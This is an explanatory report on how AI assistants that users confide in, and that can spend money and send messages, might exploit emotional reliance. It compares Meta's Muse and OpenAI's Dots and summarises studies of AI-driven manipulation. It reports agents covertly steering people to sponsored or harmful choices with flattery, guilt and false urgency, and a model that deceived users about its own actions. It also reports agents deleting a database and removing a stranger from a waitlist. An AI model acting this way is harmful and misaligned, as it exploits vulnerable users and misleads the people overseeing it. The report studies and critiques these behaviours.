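# Emotional influence by AI assistants that also act for their users

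## What changes when a trusted assistant can also act

For several years people used AI assistants mainly to answer questions and draft text, though some also used them for company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults reported using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Meanwhile companies gave assistants a web browser, an inbox and a way to pay. By late 2026 mass-market products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots could both remember details about their users and run errands for them.

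Combining trust with the ability to act creates a new problem. A person who confides in an assistant may take its suggestions much as she would take a friend's, and the assistant can now carry them out with her money and in her name.

### The terms

A relationship-like assistant is an AI system whose memory, personality and manner lead users to treat it as a friend, partner or confidant. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, similarly define an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) bases the relationship on the user's perception and treats whether the AI feels anything as largely irrelevant. An ordinary office tool can therefore become relationship-like for only some of its users.

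An agentic action is something the assistant does in the world for the user, such as making a purchase or booking, or sending a message. The assistant may first ask the user to approve that particular action (an approval request). Or it may rely on a standing permission, which the user gives once and which lets the assistant act later without asking again. The provider is the company that builds and runs the assistant.

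Emotional reliance means dependence on the assistant for comfort or company, strong enough that losing it would hurt. It is not a disorder. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the term a little more broadly, reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that eats into a person's autonomy. In 114 conversations that users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika had donated, they found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2%, and observable harm in 10.5%. Most of this attachment, then, did no damage that shows in a transcript. (A transcript is a poor place to look for financial damage, which would appear there only if the user mentioned it.)

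Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's feelings or weaknesses, or by hiding its aim, instead of by giving reasons. Telling a man truthfully that a policy covers flood damage is persuasion, but bringing up the policy minutes after he describes a nightmare about drowning, because frightened people buy, is manipulation. Coercion leaves him no acceptable alternative, and a threat to withdraw companionship he depends on might come close to that. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues) draws the same three-way distinction but makes intention part of manipulation. That fits people better than software, because a system that adjusts itself to whatever raises sales could learn to bring up the policy at that moment without anyone at the provider planning it. The definition used here therefore depends on how the influence works, not on whether anyone intended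 it.

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, grief, isolation or reliance makes pressure harder to resist at the time. For example, a healthy man of forty may be vulnerable in the week after a funeral. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that vulnerability to AI systems that can act depends on a person's situation, not only on whether they belong to a marginalised group. It adds that long use can itself alter a person's emotional state in ways that others could exploit.

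### The argument from appropriate relationships

Manzini and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the founding statement of this concern at a 2024 conference on AI ethics. An earlier version appears in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The researchers ask what would make a relationship between a user and an assistant inappropriate. They set only minimum standards, so people remain free to want quite different things beyond them.

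The argument is that these assistants encourage attachment because they talk like people and remember past conversations. They can also carry out tasks without instructions for each step and help with many areas of life, so a user who asks for coding help may confide in the same assistant later that evening. As assistants become more capable of acting on their own, users can hand over more consequential tasks, and because assistants are general, users can also hand over more kinds of task. Both make users more dependent on them.

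They set this against four values from the ethics of human relationships and derive a risk from each. A relationship should benefit the person, but an assistant can harm its user with abuse or bad advice. It should also leave her room to flourish, and an assistant that always agrees with her may stunt her growth. Respect for autonomy, her capacity to act on her own motives, rules out exploiting her emotional dependence. Care, a commitment to meeting her needs, rules out letting her depend on the assistant in practical matters and then withdrawing it. They illustrate this material dependence with a visually impaired user who turns down a navigation support programme because the assistant already helps her navigate.

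Much of the argument depends on two further points. The developer is a third party in every such relationship and can make decisions that hurt the user, who can do little in return. The assistant also loses nothing when the user is disappointed, angry or no longer trusts it, so these ordinary sanctions don't restrain it as they would a friend.

The paper makes a philosophical argument without experiments, and it concedes that the analogy with human relationships is imperfect, since some users choose an AI precisely because it is not a person. It also discusses emotional and material dependence separately. The concrete harm it links to exploited attachment is that users may give up more private data, and it does not consider how attachment could affect purchases that the assistant itself makes. When an assistant that users confide in also pays their bills, they depend on it both emotionally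 and materially, and leaving it means losing both kinds of support.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a 78-year-old widow with mild memory loss talks every night to an assistant that has access to her payment card and email. At 11 p.m. one evening, it suggests a $2,400 cruise. The seller pays the assistant's provider a commission.

Nothing in these facts makes it a bad cruise, and the assistant need not tell her anything false about it.

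### From confiding to consequence

Five steps connect what a user confides to what happens to them: disclosure, suggestion, approval, execution and aftermath. An assistant that only talks takes part in some of these steps, while one that also acts takes part in all five.

**Disclosure.** Suppose a user has said that evenings are the hardest part of her day. Any assistant can use the remark in later replies, but one with access to her payment card, inbox and other tools can also act on it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a selling point that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified companions with memory, timed wake-ups and tools. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. A timer later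 woke her companion, and it searched the school's website without being asked. She was deeply moved, but the same mechanism could have fetched a merchant's page instead.

The stored material may also be wrong. Feng and colleagues found that some companion systems record the model's impressions of the user without letting her confirm them. One assistant built for tasks deliberately keeps its guesses out of the user's file. A companion system could add "Lonely, spends when sad" to the widow's record even if she never said it.

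**Suggestion.** According to a University of Cambridge summary of their work, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn describe a possible market in intentions that people are still forming. In their example, an assistant recalls that the user felt overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had discussed, so the private disclosure determines when the offer is made. They called this an industry aspiration at the time, which makes it a forecast rather than evidence of current practice, but it would require little new technology. An unprompted message at 11 p.m. that would look odd from a travel agent would look normal from a companion, since Feng and colleagues found that companion systems contact users without a task to discuss, purely on the basis of the relationship.

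A program that only talks can choose its moment too. Its suggestion then has to survive until the user does something about it.

The two kinds of assistant differ most in what the user must do to approve a suggestion. If the widow's assistant could only talk, she would have to leave the conversation, find the cruise, read a page that somebody else wrote and type in her card number. Each step would give her a chance to reconsider. If the assistant can also act, she only has to answer a question from the same trusted assistant that suggested the cruise.

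Most people do want to be asked for confirmation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they demanded confirmation before irreversible actions that others would see, and that their regrets were more about unauthorised actions than wrong answers. But these requests may not protect users much. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful and clicking through familiar prompts, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents' repeated requests for approval make users more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. These problems come from fatigue and arise even when users feel no affection for the agent.

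An assistant can seem warm and empathetic without being competent, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, and its warmth can encourage people to delegate without giving them evidence that they should. Turning down a companion may also feel like rejecting it, whereas an unwanted reminder, Feng and colleagues observe, is merely unhelpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) deliberately worded its permission prompts so that they didn't recommend approval, but the widow's prompt follows a recommendation from the assistant she confides in every night.

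Manzini and colleagues borrow the standard account of valid consent from medical ethics. It requires that she have the capacity to decide, decide free of others' control, and know the relevant facts. Memory loss may impair her capacity, emotional reliance may limit her freedom, and she may not know about the commission. Tapping "yes" doesn't show that she meets any of these conditions. The older legal doctrine of undue influence addresses part of the problem by letting courts set aside contracts obtained by abusing another person's trust.

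With a standing permission, the assistant doesn't have to ask at all. Suppose that in a cheerful week a user told the assistant to book anything nice under $3,000. The permission would still apply on a bad night in November. Other things besides mood can change in between, and a user who forgets giving the permission won't think to withdraw it.

The delay between feeling an emotion and acting on it used to give people some protection. One-click shopping removed much of that delay, but the customer still had to visit the shop, and the seller didn't know she had been crying. An assistant that can act for her can do so within seconds, even while she believes she is only asking for information. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

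In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly documented failures of deployed AI systems. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved systems working with high autonomy. The figures cover only failures that reporters and databases picked up, so they don't measure how often such failures happen in use. An agent can act too fast for people to stop it. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

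A user can ignore bad advice the next morning, but they have to cancel a booking, if the merchant allows it, and they can't take back a sent email. The widow may not remember agreeing to the charge, and the confirmation arrives in an inbox that the assistant can read. If the charge looks strange to her, she would naturally ask the same assistant that made it.

An assistant's actions can also affect people other than its user. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent testing what a booking system would let it do removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put that person back. If the widow's assistant writes to her sister to call off a visit that clashes with the cruise, the sister loses the visit because of a conversation she took no part in.

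On the public record, very little of this has happened to people who were attached to the assistant that acted. Wang and colleagues classed 54 incidents as unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. Of these, 49 involved low autonomy, mostly people harmed through conversation, and the case they describe from the other five is a driver who trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much. So far, the worst emotional cases and the worst cases of unwanted action have mostly involved different systems. That is some reason for caution about the whole concern, but it is limited reassurance because the researchers took their snapshot of the incident databases in June 2026, three months before Meta launched Muse.

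### What the same access can do for her

An assistant that can see a card statement can find a subscription its user stopped using two years ago. If it can also act, it can cancel the subscription, which matters most to people who give up halfway through the cancellation menus. It can also flag an unfamiliar charge or an email posing as the user's bank. An assistant's speed can look dangerous, but a user facing fraud needs it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price after purchase, where the Dot starts a refund request once the user approves. The example is advertising, but it is plausible.

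For some people, a task will not get done unless an assistant does it. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice agents already serve as assistive technology for people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis. Someone who cannot fill in a form gets little help from advice on how to do it. A rule that stopped assistants from making payments for any lonely or forgetful user would protect these users from bad purchases, but it would also keep them from managing their own affairs. Proposals for narrower limits, such as a delay before large payments, are based on this objection.

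Memory and intimacy can also help the user. An assistant that has talked with the widow every night is better placed than her bank to notice that she has asked the same question three times. It could then put off the booking until morning, if its provider built it to do so.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes a reminder that serves a goal the user has stated, which can preserve her agency, from a personalised prompt designed to increase her consumption or attachment, which can undermine it. If the widow had said in January that she wanted to see the Norwegian coast and asked to hear when fares fell, the 11 p.m. message would be a service she had requested. If the system had picked the hour because she buys more when she is lonely, the message would be manipulation, even with the same ship at the same price. She could not tell the two apart from the message alone, and the provider earns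 a commission, so it has a reason to prefer whichever one sells.

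## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots

Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI released Dots on September 29. Both agents have a friendly character, can spend a user's money and write in her name, and keep working after she closes the app. Neither company sells its agent as a friend, which may matter under laws on companion chatbots. Meta presents Muse as help with errands and big goals, and OpenAI launched Dots mostly for work. Whether either becomes a relationship-like assistant therefore depends a good deal on who uses it.

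### Muse

People can use Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta promises that talking to it "works just like messaging another person". In WhatsApp, it appears in the same list as the user's chats with friends and family. The user gives Muse a goal, and it makes a plan, then opens a browser, fills in forms or negotiates on the user's behalf. The examples are everyday tasks, such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Most of it is free, so people who would never pay for a productivity tool can use it too.

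Muse's unprompted suggestions come from its memory. In one of Meta's examples, a user has saved a recipe video on Instagram. Muse can turn it into a grocery list, propose a menu for her dinner party and recall her friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Few people would object to that, but a system that can recall dietary restrictions can also recall a remark about lonely evenings. Meta doesn't describe any kind of remark that Muse avoids bringing up.

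The user can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned. This works best for facts she remembers sharing, because she would first have to find out about anything Muse had inferred.

Sataua (2026) reports in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* that Meta introduced Muse first and later gave it a mascot called Jolly, a fuzzy figure with rosy cheeks that users can customise. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted Jolly memes, and Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions to announce that their services work with Muse.

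### What happens when Muse buys something

Suppose the widow from the earlier example uses Muse, and at 11 p.m. Muse proposes the $2,400 cruise.

Muse runs on a virtual machine, in effect its own computer inside Meta's cloud. Another agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and the system keeps the two apart. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when it needs to. If a malicious web page tricked Muse into emailing the widow's bank statement to a stranger, the Sentinel could block the email.

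Muse must also check with the widow before it buys anything. According to Sataua, it can search for a product, work through the checkout and show the user the total for final approval. By the time it asks her, Muse has already chosen the ship and filled in the forms.

When she approves a purchase, Link, Stripe's payment service, generates a card number that works only once. Muse never receives her real card number, and a thief who copied the single-use number could not use it again. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and price drops, and guarantees returns on some of them. These protections would help if she ordered shoes on impulse, but they look less useful for a cruise.

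Finally, the purchase appears in an audit trail, which shows everything Muse has done and plans to do. The plans are the more useful part, because she can still cancel them. But a woman with memory loss may not think to open the audit trail.

She would still have bought the cruise if all of these controls had worked perfectly. They protect her from a thief, from a hijacked agent and from an agent that acts without asking. In its launch release, Meta describes the Sentinel as guarding what leaves the machine, but not as checking whether Muse raised a purchase at a bad moment or drew on something the user had confided. Only the approval request depends on her judgement, which the late-night suggestion has already influenced.

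### The advertising promise and the cut of each sale

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, but it promises that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on her virtual machine, with its ad systems. If Meta keeps that promise, the widow's remarks to Muse about her evenings won't lead to cruise ads in her Instagram feed. Meta may still use her interactions to train its models unless she opts out. The company has also announced a later version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the conversations.

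However, an assistant can make a sales pitch in conversation without an ad system. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), summarising a report in the newsletter Platformer, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then lose its cut if Muse talked the widow out of buying the cruise.

How much Meta's planned cut matters depends on terms that the summary doesn't give. A small flat fee from every merchant would give Meta no reason to prefer a cruise to a train ticket. A percentage would make the more expensive option more profitable, and different rates for different merchants would resemble the commission in the invented case. Meta also has a reason not to push users to spend more, because Muse attracts them partly by saving them money and would lose them if it became known for padding their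 bills. The planned cut doesn't show that Muse steers anyone towards a purchase, but it leaves Meta with one commercial motive even if the company fully honours its advertising promise.

### Dots

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes Dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. Sataua mentions berets, bow ties and glasses among the accessories. Choosing a character, name or accessories is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls the agents "an extension of you" in a heading. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), uses the slightly stronger *bunshin*, a word for a person's double or other self.

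Users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and they can call it when they want to think aloud. On its Japanese page, OpenAI promises that as they work together, the dot learns the user's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work. OpenAI means this to describe a good colleague, but it would also fit someone who knows how to persuade the user.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory. A man who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about his divorce, for example, may have decided what to share when the worst it could do was give bad advice. Whatever ChatGPT stored can now inform an agent that has a browser and can act on his accounts. He agreed at some point to the memory and to the agent's access, but he may never have considered the two together.

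He also has less control over that memory than a Muse user. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security guide based on OpenAI's help pages, reports that users currently cannot view, delete or directly change individual dot memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't remove what the dot already has. He could get rid of a wrong or painful entry by deleting the whole dot, but that would be hard if he has grown fond of it.

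Dots look for work without being told to. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. During this background search, the dot uses read-only tools, so it cannot change anything in the user's connected apps. It can still suggest an action the user did not request, and it can do all the preparation before making the suggestion.

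The launch examples were mostly office tasks. By December OpenAI was also describing uses outside work. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in the internet bill, watch for apartments within a budget or help rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. Rearranging shifts also affects the other volunteers, who have not approved the dot's actions.

### What a dot must ask about

According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user gives a dot goals and defines what it may do on its own, and a feature called Custom Rules records her preferences. Before the dot acts, there is a separate check. As with Muse, the agent proposing an action doesn't make the final decision on whether to take it.

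A lasting rule can help or hurt, depending on when the user writes it and what it permits. A woman who knows she shops when she is upset might want a rule against evening purchases. Another, tired of being asked, might write a standing permission that lets her dot act without checking with her.

The settings for websites show how such permissions build up. Xcelcor explains that a user who chooses "Always ask" is asked before the dot opens each new site. She can also choose "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to supported websites with a saved password once she approves the login. With the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so her approval of one login may also cover visits days later.

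OpenAI designed dots to ask the user before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money or changing a password, the user has to take over. Which rule applies depends on the kind of action, not on how much money the user could lose. The widow would have to make a $50 bank transfer to her grandson herself, but the $2,400 cruise is a purchase, so her dot could handle everything except the approval.

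ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI added on 13 November, makes that "yes" more deliberate. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, lists the steps: the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and passes a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The wallet gives the dot a payment token in place of the card details. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company calls it the first wallet that both hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. (Link was already hiding the card from Muse, so the check is the part to look at.)

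A fingerprint proves that the right person approved. It would stop a grandchild who picked up the phone, or a dot that a web page had tricked into buying something. But it is no better than a tap at showing that her consent is valid. The extra steps might still protect her slightly more than a bare "yes" in a chat window, because they give her a few more seconds and another look at the total. The benefit is small because people often approve familiar requests without reading them.

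Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually and expects users to delegate more over time. For now, some retailers ban AI agents from their sites, which limits delegation for reasons unrelated to users' welfare.

The Wallet also launched to a much smaller group than the agent did, opening only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with a US-issued card. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Under the Wallet's launch terms, a new Plus subscriber gets the dot and the saved logins but not the fingerprint check. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, and a dot signed in to one of them could presumably pay with that card. The subscriber would then be relying on the dot to ask her before paying, as it normally does.

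### How the two compare

| Action | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading connected apps | Runs on the access the user has granted | Runs on the access the user has granted; background searches are read-only |
| Opening a website | The Sentinel decides and asks the user when needed | Asks before each new site under "Always ask" |
| Signing in | Uses stored logins without seeing them | Asks once, then stays signed in until the session expires |
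| Sending an email | Asks first; the user can also restrict Muse to reading | Asks before sensitive actions; the tester's dot sent his invoice only after he approved |
| Buying something | Asks first and shows the total | Asks first; the Wallet adds a security check |
| Transferring money | Meta's launch release gives no separate rule | The user must do it herself |
| Removing one memory | The user can tell Muse to forget it | The user cannot do this at present |

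Officially, both products ask before each purchase rather than relying on a standing permission to buy. Standing permission mostly covers the earlier work of reading, searching, comparing and filling in forms. The agent can therefore choose when to ask, which product to propose and how to word the request, while the user decides only at the end.

Negotiation is harder to classify. Muse checks before it sends an email, but selling a car takes several rounds of offers and replies, and it is unclear from Meta's release whether the owner approves each one. If she approves only the final price, the agent will already have told a stranger a lot in her name.

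An assistant can also ask for permission so well that people stop minding. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes the first days with a dot named Puck, after Shakespeare's sprite. Puck started with very little access and asked for more only when a task required it. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, and grew comfortable letting Puck do more. This is good design by the usual security standards, since an agent shouldn't have access it doesn't need. But a series of small, reasonable requests could also lead a lonelier user to grant access that she would have refused on the first day. Voorhees is one technology reviewer writing after a few days of work tasks. The review shows that the pacing felt pleasant, but it doesn't test whether Puck's character contributed to that.

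Afterwards the user needs an honest record of what the agent did. Muse has an audit trail, and Dots has an Activity view that lists tasks and shows each step of any task the user opens. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, but the episode is still a good reason to want a log that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The conversation was also hard to use as a record when Voorhees tried Dots in October, because a user could have only one dot, its single thread grew long, and the search function didn't work in it.

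### The dispute over the characters

Critics disagree about what the characters are for. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and often criticises the AI industry, told Sataua that they are "entirely marketing" and exist to win press coverage. On that view they are silly but fairly harmless. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, gave a more worrying account. People who find a character cute and friendly may infer that the agent behind it is safe and trustworthy, and may treat it "less like software and more like a companion or assistant". They would form that impression before seeing much of the agent's work.

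Joseph's suggestion is an expert's guess about consumers, and the article gives no measurements to support it, but it fits the earlier point about warmth and delegation. If he is right, the character most affects early decisions, such as which inbox to connect and which login to approve, and those are also the decisions that last.

OpenAI gave practical reasons for its design. Its team wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work, and tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and various textures before choosing a flexible set of shapes, colours and accessories. Names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart, especially when several share a workspace, and animation shows when an agent is busy. These reasons are reasonably convincing for an office, but weaker for someone at home with only one dot. Agents also don't need fur to be distinguishable, though they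 might need it to be approachable. Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design.

Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, objected in a statement on 30 September to the use of kids' mascots for AI agents. OpenAI limits Dots on its personal plans to people aged 18 and over, which partly addresses this concern, though younger children can still find the character appealing without an account. An age limit also does not protect vulnerable adults, such as the 78-year-old widow.

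So far the public seems wary. Sataua cites a survey by Vogue Business, a fashion trade publication, in which 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details. Only 31% said they would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste and purchase history. *Fortune* had reported these figures by 11 September, well before Dots appeared, so they can't show how the plush characters affected trust. The survey also asked what people expect to do, which is often a poor guide to what they do once a product is free and available in WhatsApp.

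The two figures reflect different problems. Link and the Wallet both address the concern behind the 72% figure, because the agent never sees the card. They do much less for someone who doubts that an agent should choose her purchases at all. A company could remove the fear of theft, and much healthy reluctance along with it, without making the agent's suggestions more trustworthy.

### Tests of emotional reliance

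Meta's launch release covers privacy, safety and security at some length but reports no test of emotional reliance on Muse. OpenAI's safety page for Dots has sections on understanding the user's meaning, security, workspaces, sign-ins, control of information and rules for action, but none devoted to emotional reliance. Either company may run such tests without announcing them there.

A test of the underlying chat model could show whether it encourages a lonely person to rely on it, but not whether that person then approves purchases they would otherwise refuse. To measure that, researchers would have to present the same offer to people through an agent they had grown close to and through one they had not, then count how many accepted and how many wanted their money back a week later.

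## Experiments in which an AI steered people's choices

Nobody appears to have published that experiment, but researchers have tested parts of it. Several controlled trials show that a conversation with an AI can change what people choose. In most of them, participants had not used the assistant before and used it for only one session.

### Hidden incentives in imaginary purchases

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 adults hypothetical decisions to make and an AI agent to discuss them with. Half the participants made consumer decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The other half decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the consumer decisions, the harmful options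 were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and did more than the user needed, and one with a low upfront price and expensive subscription fees.

Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions. The neutral agent was told to look after the user's interests. The manipulative agent had a secret target product and was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose that product, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. Another agent had the same target plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

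In the consumer problems, people moved to a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another, in 28.3% of decisions with the neutral agent and 61.4% with the manipulative one. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics did not increase the rate, which was 59.6%. In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8% with the neutral agent and about 42% with either manipulative agent. The abstract gives slightly different figures from the detailed results used here.

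Of the people who discussed purchases with the manipulative agent, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. With the tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs, so the tactics made the agent's ulterior motive easier to detect without making the agent more effective.

If we include people who preferred a harmful option throughout, about 52 of every 100 consumer decisions ended in a harmful choice with the neutral agent and about 85 with the manipulative one. That difference is large, but someone choosing at random would have picked a harmful option 75 times in 100, so a good part of it seems to be help that the neutral agent gave and the manipulative agent withheld. The ratings partly support this. The good product's rating rose by 1 point with the neutral agent and fell by 0.6 with the manipulative one. But the secret target's rating rose by 1.5 points with the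 manipulative agent and only 0.2 with the neutral one, which withheld help can't easily explain.

Participants bought nothing, and the needs and budgets were those of a user the researchers had invented. Each participant made three decisions. The main tests treated these as coming from different people, but the pattern was the same in a model that accounted for the repeated decisions. The researchers rightly excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness for ethical reasons, but this removed many of the vulnerable users this report is concerned with. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the consumer problems, though this is a weak result from 116 people.

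### Google DeepMind's investment task

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, health supplements and investing. The 10,101 participants were in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

In the investing task, participants thought they were trying out a new platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini, which had covert instructions to promote one fund. One version of the instructions called for manipulative techniques, while the other gave only the goal and prohibited deception. A control group read cards that also favoured one fund. The experiment therefore compares the effect of a conversation with that of biased written information, and a comparison with balanced information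 might have shown a larger effect.

Afterwards, participants received a small bonus on top of their pay, $1 in the American version. They could keep it or stake some of it on the portfolio they had just chosen. They believed that a replay of past market data would then double the stake, return it or halve it. (The replay was fictional, as the researchers later explained to them.)

In the control group, 531 of 1,020 people staked money, or 52.1%. Among those who had talked to the version of Gemini with manipulative instructions, 713 of 1,144 did, or 62.3%. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 1.52. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't:

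- control group: 531 ÷ 489 = 1.09
- after talking to Gemini: 713 ÷ 431 = 1.65
- odds ratio: 1.65 ÷ 1.09, or about 1.52 before rounding

The odds ratio (OR) of 1.52 means that about ten more people in every hundred staked money, not that 52% more people did. To calculate the new rate from an odds ratio, we need the control group's rate, p₀. The new rate is then OR × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀). If only 10% of people would have acted anyway, the same odds ratio adds about four people per hundred.

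Those ten people did not necessarily make the worse choice. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a staked dollar would return $1.17 on average, more than keeping it. Gemini had argued for a fund, not for staking the bonus. The extra stakes seem to show that people felt more confident in a portfolio the AI had influenced, and whether that confidence hurts them depends on the portfolio. The 33 per hundred in Sabour and colleagues is a better count of plainly worse choices, but it comes from imaginary purchases.

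The AI had a much bigger effect on choices about the imaginary $1,000. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65.1% switched to the one Gemini promoted, compared with 35.2% in the control group, a difference of about 30 percentage points. The two measures cover different groups and different actions, so we shouldn't conclude that decisions about real money are exactly three times harder to influence.

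Still, the other two topics also suggest that people are harder to sway when real money is involved. In the health task, participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, the closest these experiments came to a purchase. Among participants who had started on the other side, the manipulative version of Gemini changed the preferences of 55.1%, compared with 46.3% for the cards. But 11.0% paid for a trial after talking to Gemini and 9.7% after reading the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Donations in the policy task rose from 12.1% to 14.7%, which could also be chance.

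The researchers also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when its prompt called for them and 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal. The two versions were mostly equally effective at changing people's minds, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds. An AI judge counted the cues, though, and it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases.

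Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind as a success, even if a fair argument had produced it. They list companionship among the settings that still need testing.

### Shopping assistants with a sponsor

The experiment most similar to the widow's cruise involved e-books. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

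With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. The share was about the same, 26.8%, with a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. All five models had similar effects.

Most of the difference therefore came from the sales instruction, not the conversation itself. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result. Researchers recruited 450 people to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They recruited another 150 to act as the human advisers. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave.

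The chatbots often steered users by making unsponsored books unappealing, either with warnings or with dull descriptions. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Lavish praise made no measurable difference, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. A user can check a false claim about a cruise, but will find it harder to notice that the assistant made every alternative sound dull.

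After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants in each condition kept it, and no condition differed reliably from the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people stood by its suggestions as often as by their own choices. They may be right, but the conviction can't have been very strong in any group, since most people took the $1 even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

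The persuading chatbot changed which book people took home without making them more likely to take one. The sponsor would still have benefited. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, at about 35%, roughly 21 of every hundred people who talked to the chatbot would have left with a sponsored book, compared with 8 of every hundred who used search.

If the widow has already decided on a cruise, the experiment suggests that an assistant with a sales instruction could change which one she books. There is much less evidence that it could get her to spend $2,400 on a cruise when she had no plans to travel. Supplement trials, donations and kept books did not reliably increase, and the clearest increase was in a bet of about a dollar.

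The study has other limits. Participants had to choose a book and didn't pay for it, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest. The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the books' price instead, but participants didn't know that while choosing.

### Whether disclosure helps

Salvi and colleagues also tested disclosure by warning one group that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling each of those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The drop of about six points from the unlabelled version could be due to chance, but a modest benefit is also possible. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but participants had more trouble spotting what it was promoting. On average, only 9.5% of the products a participant named as promoted really were,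 counting participants who noticed nothing as zero.

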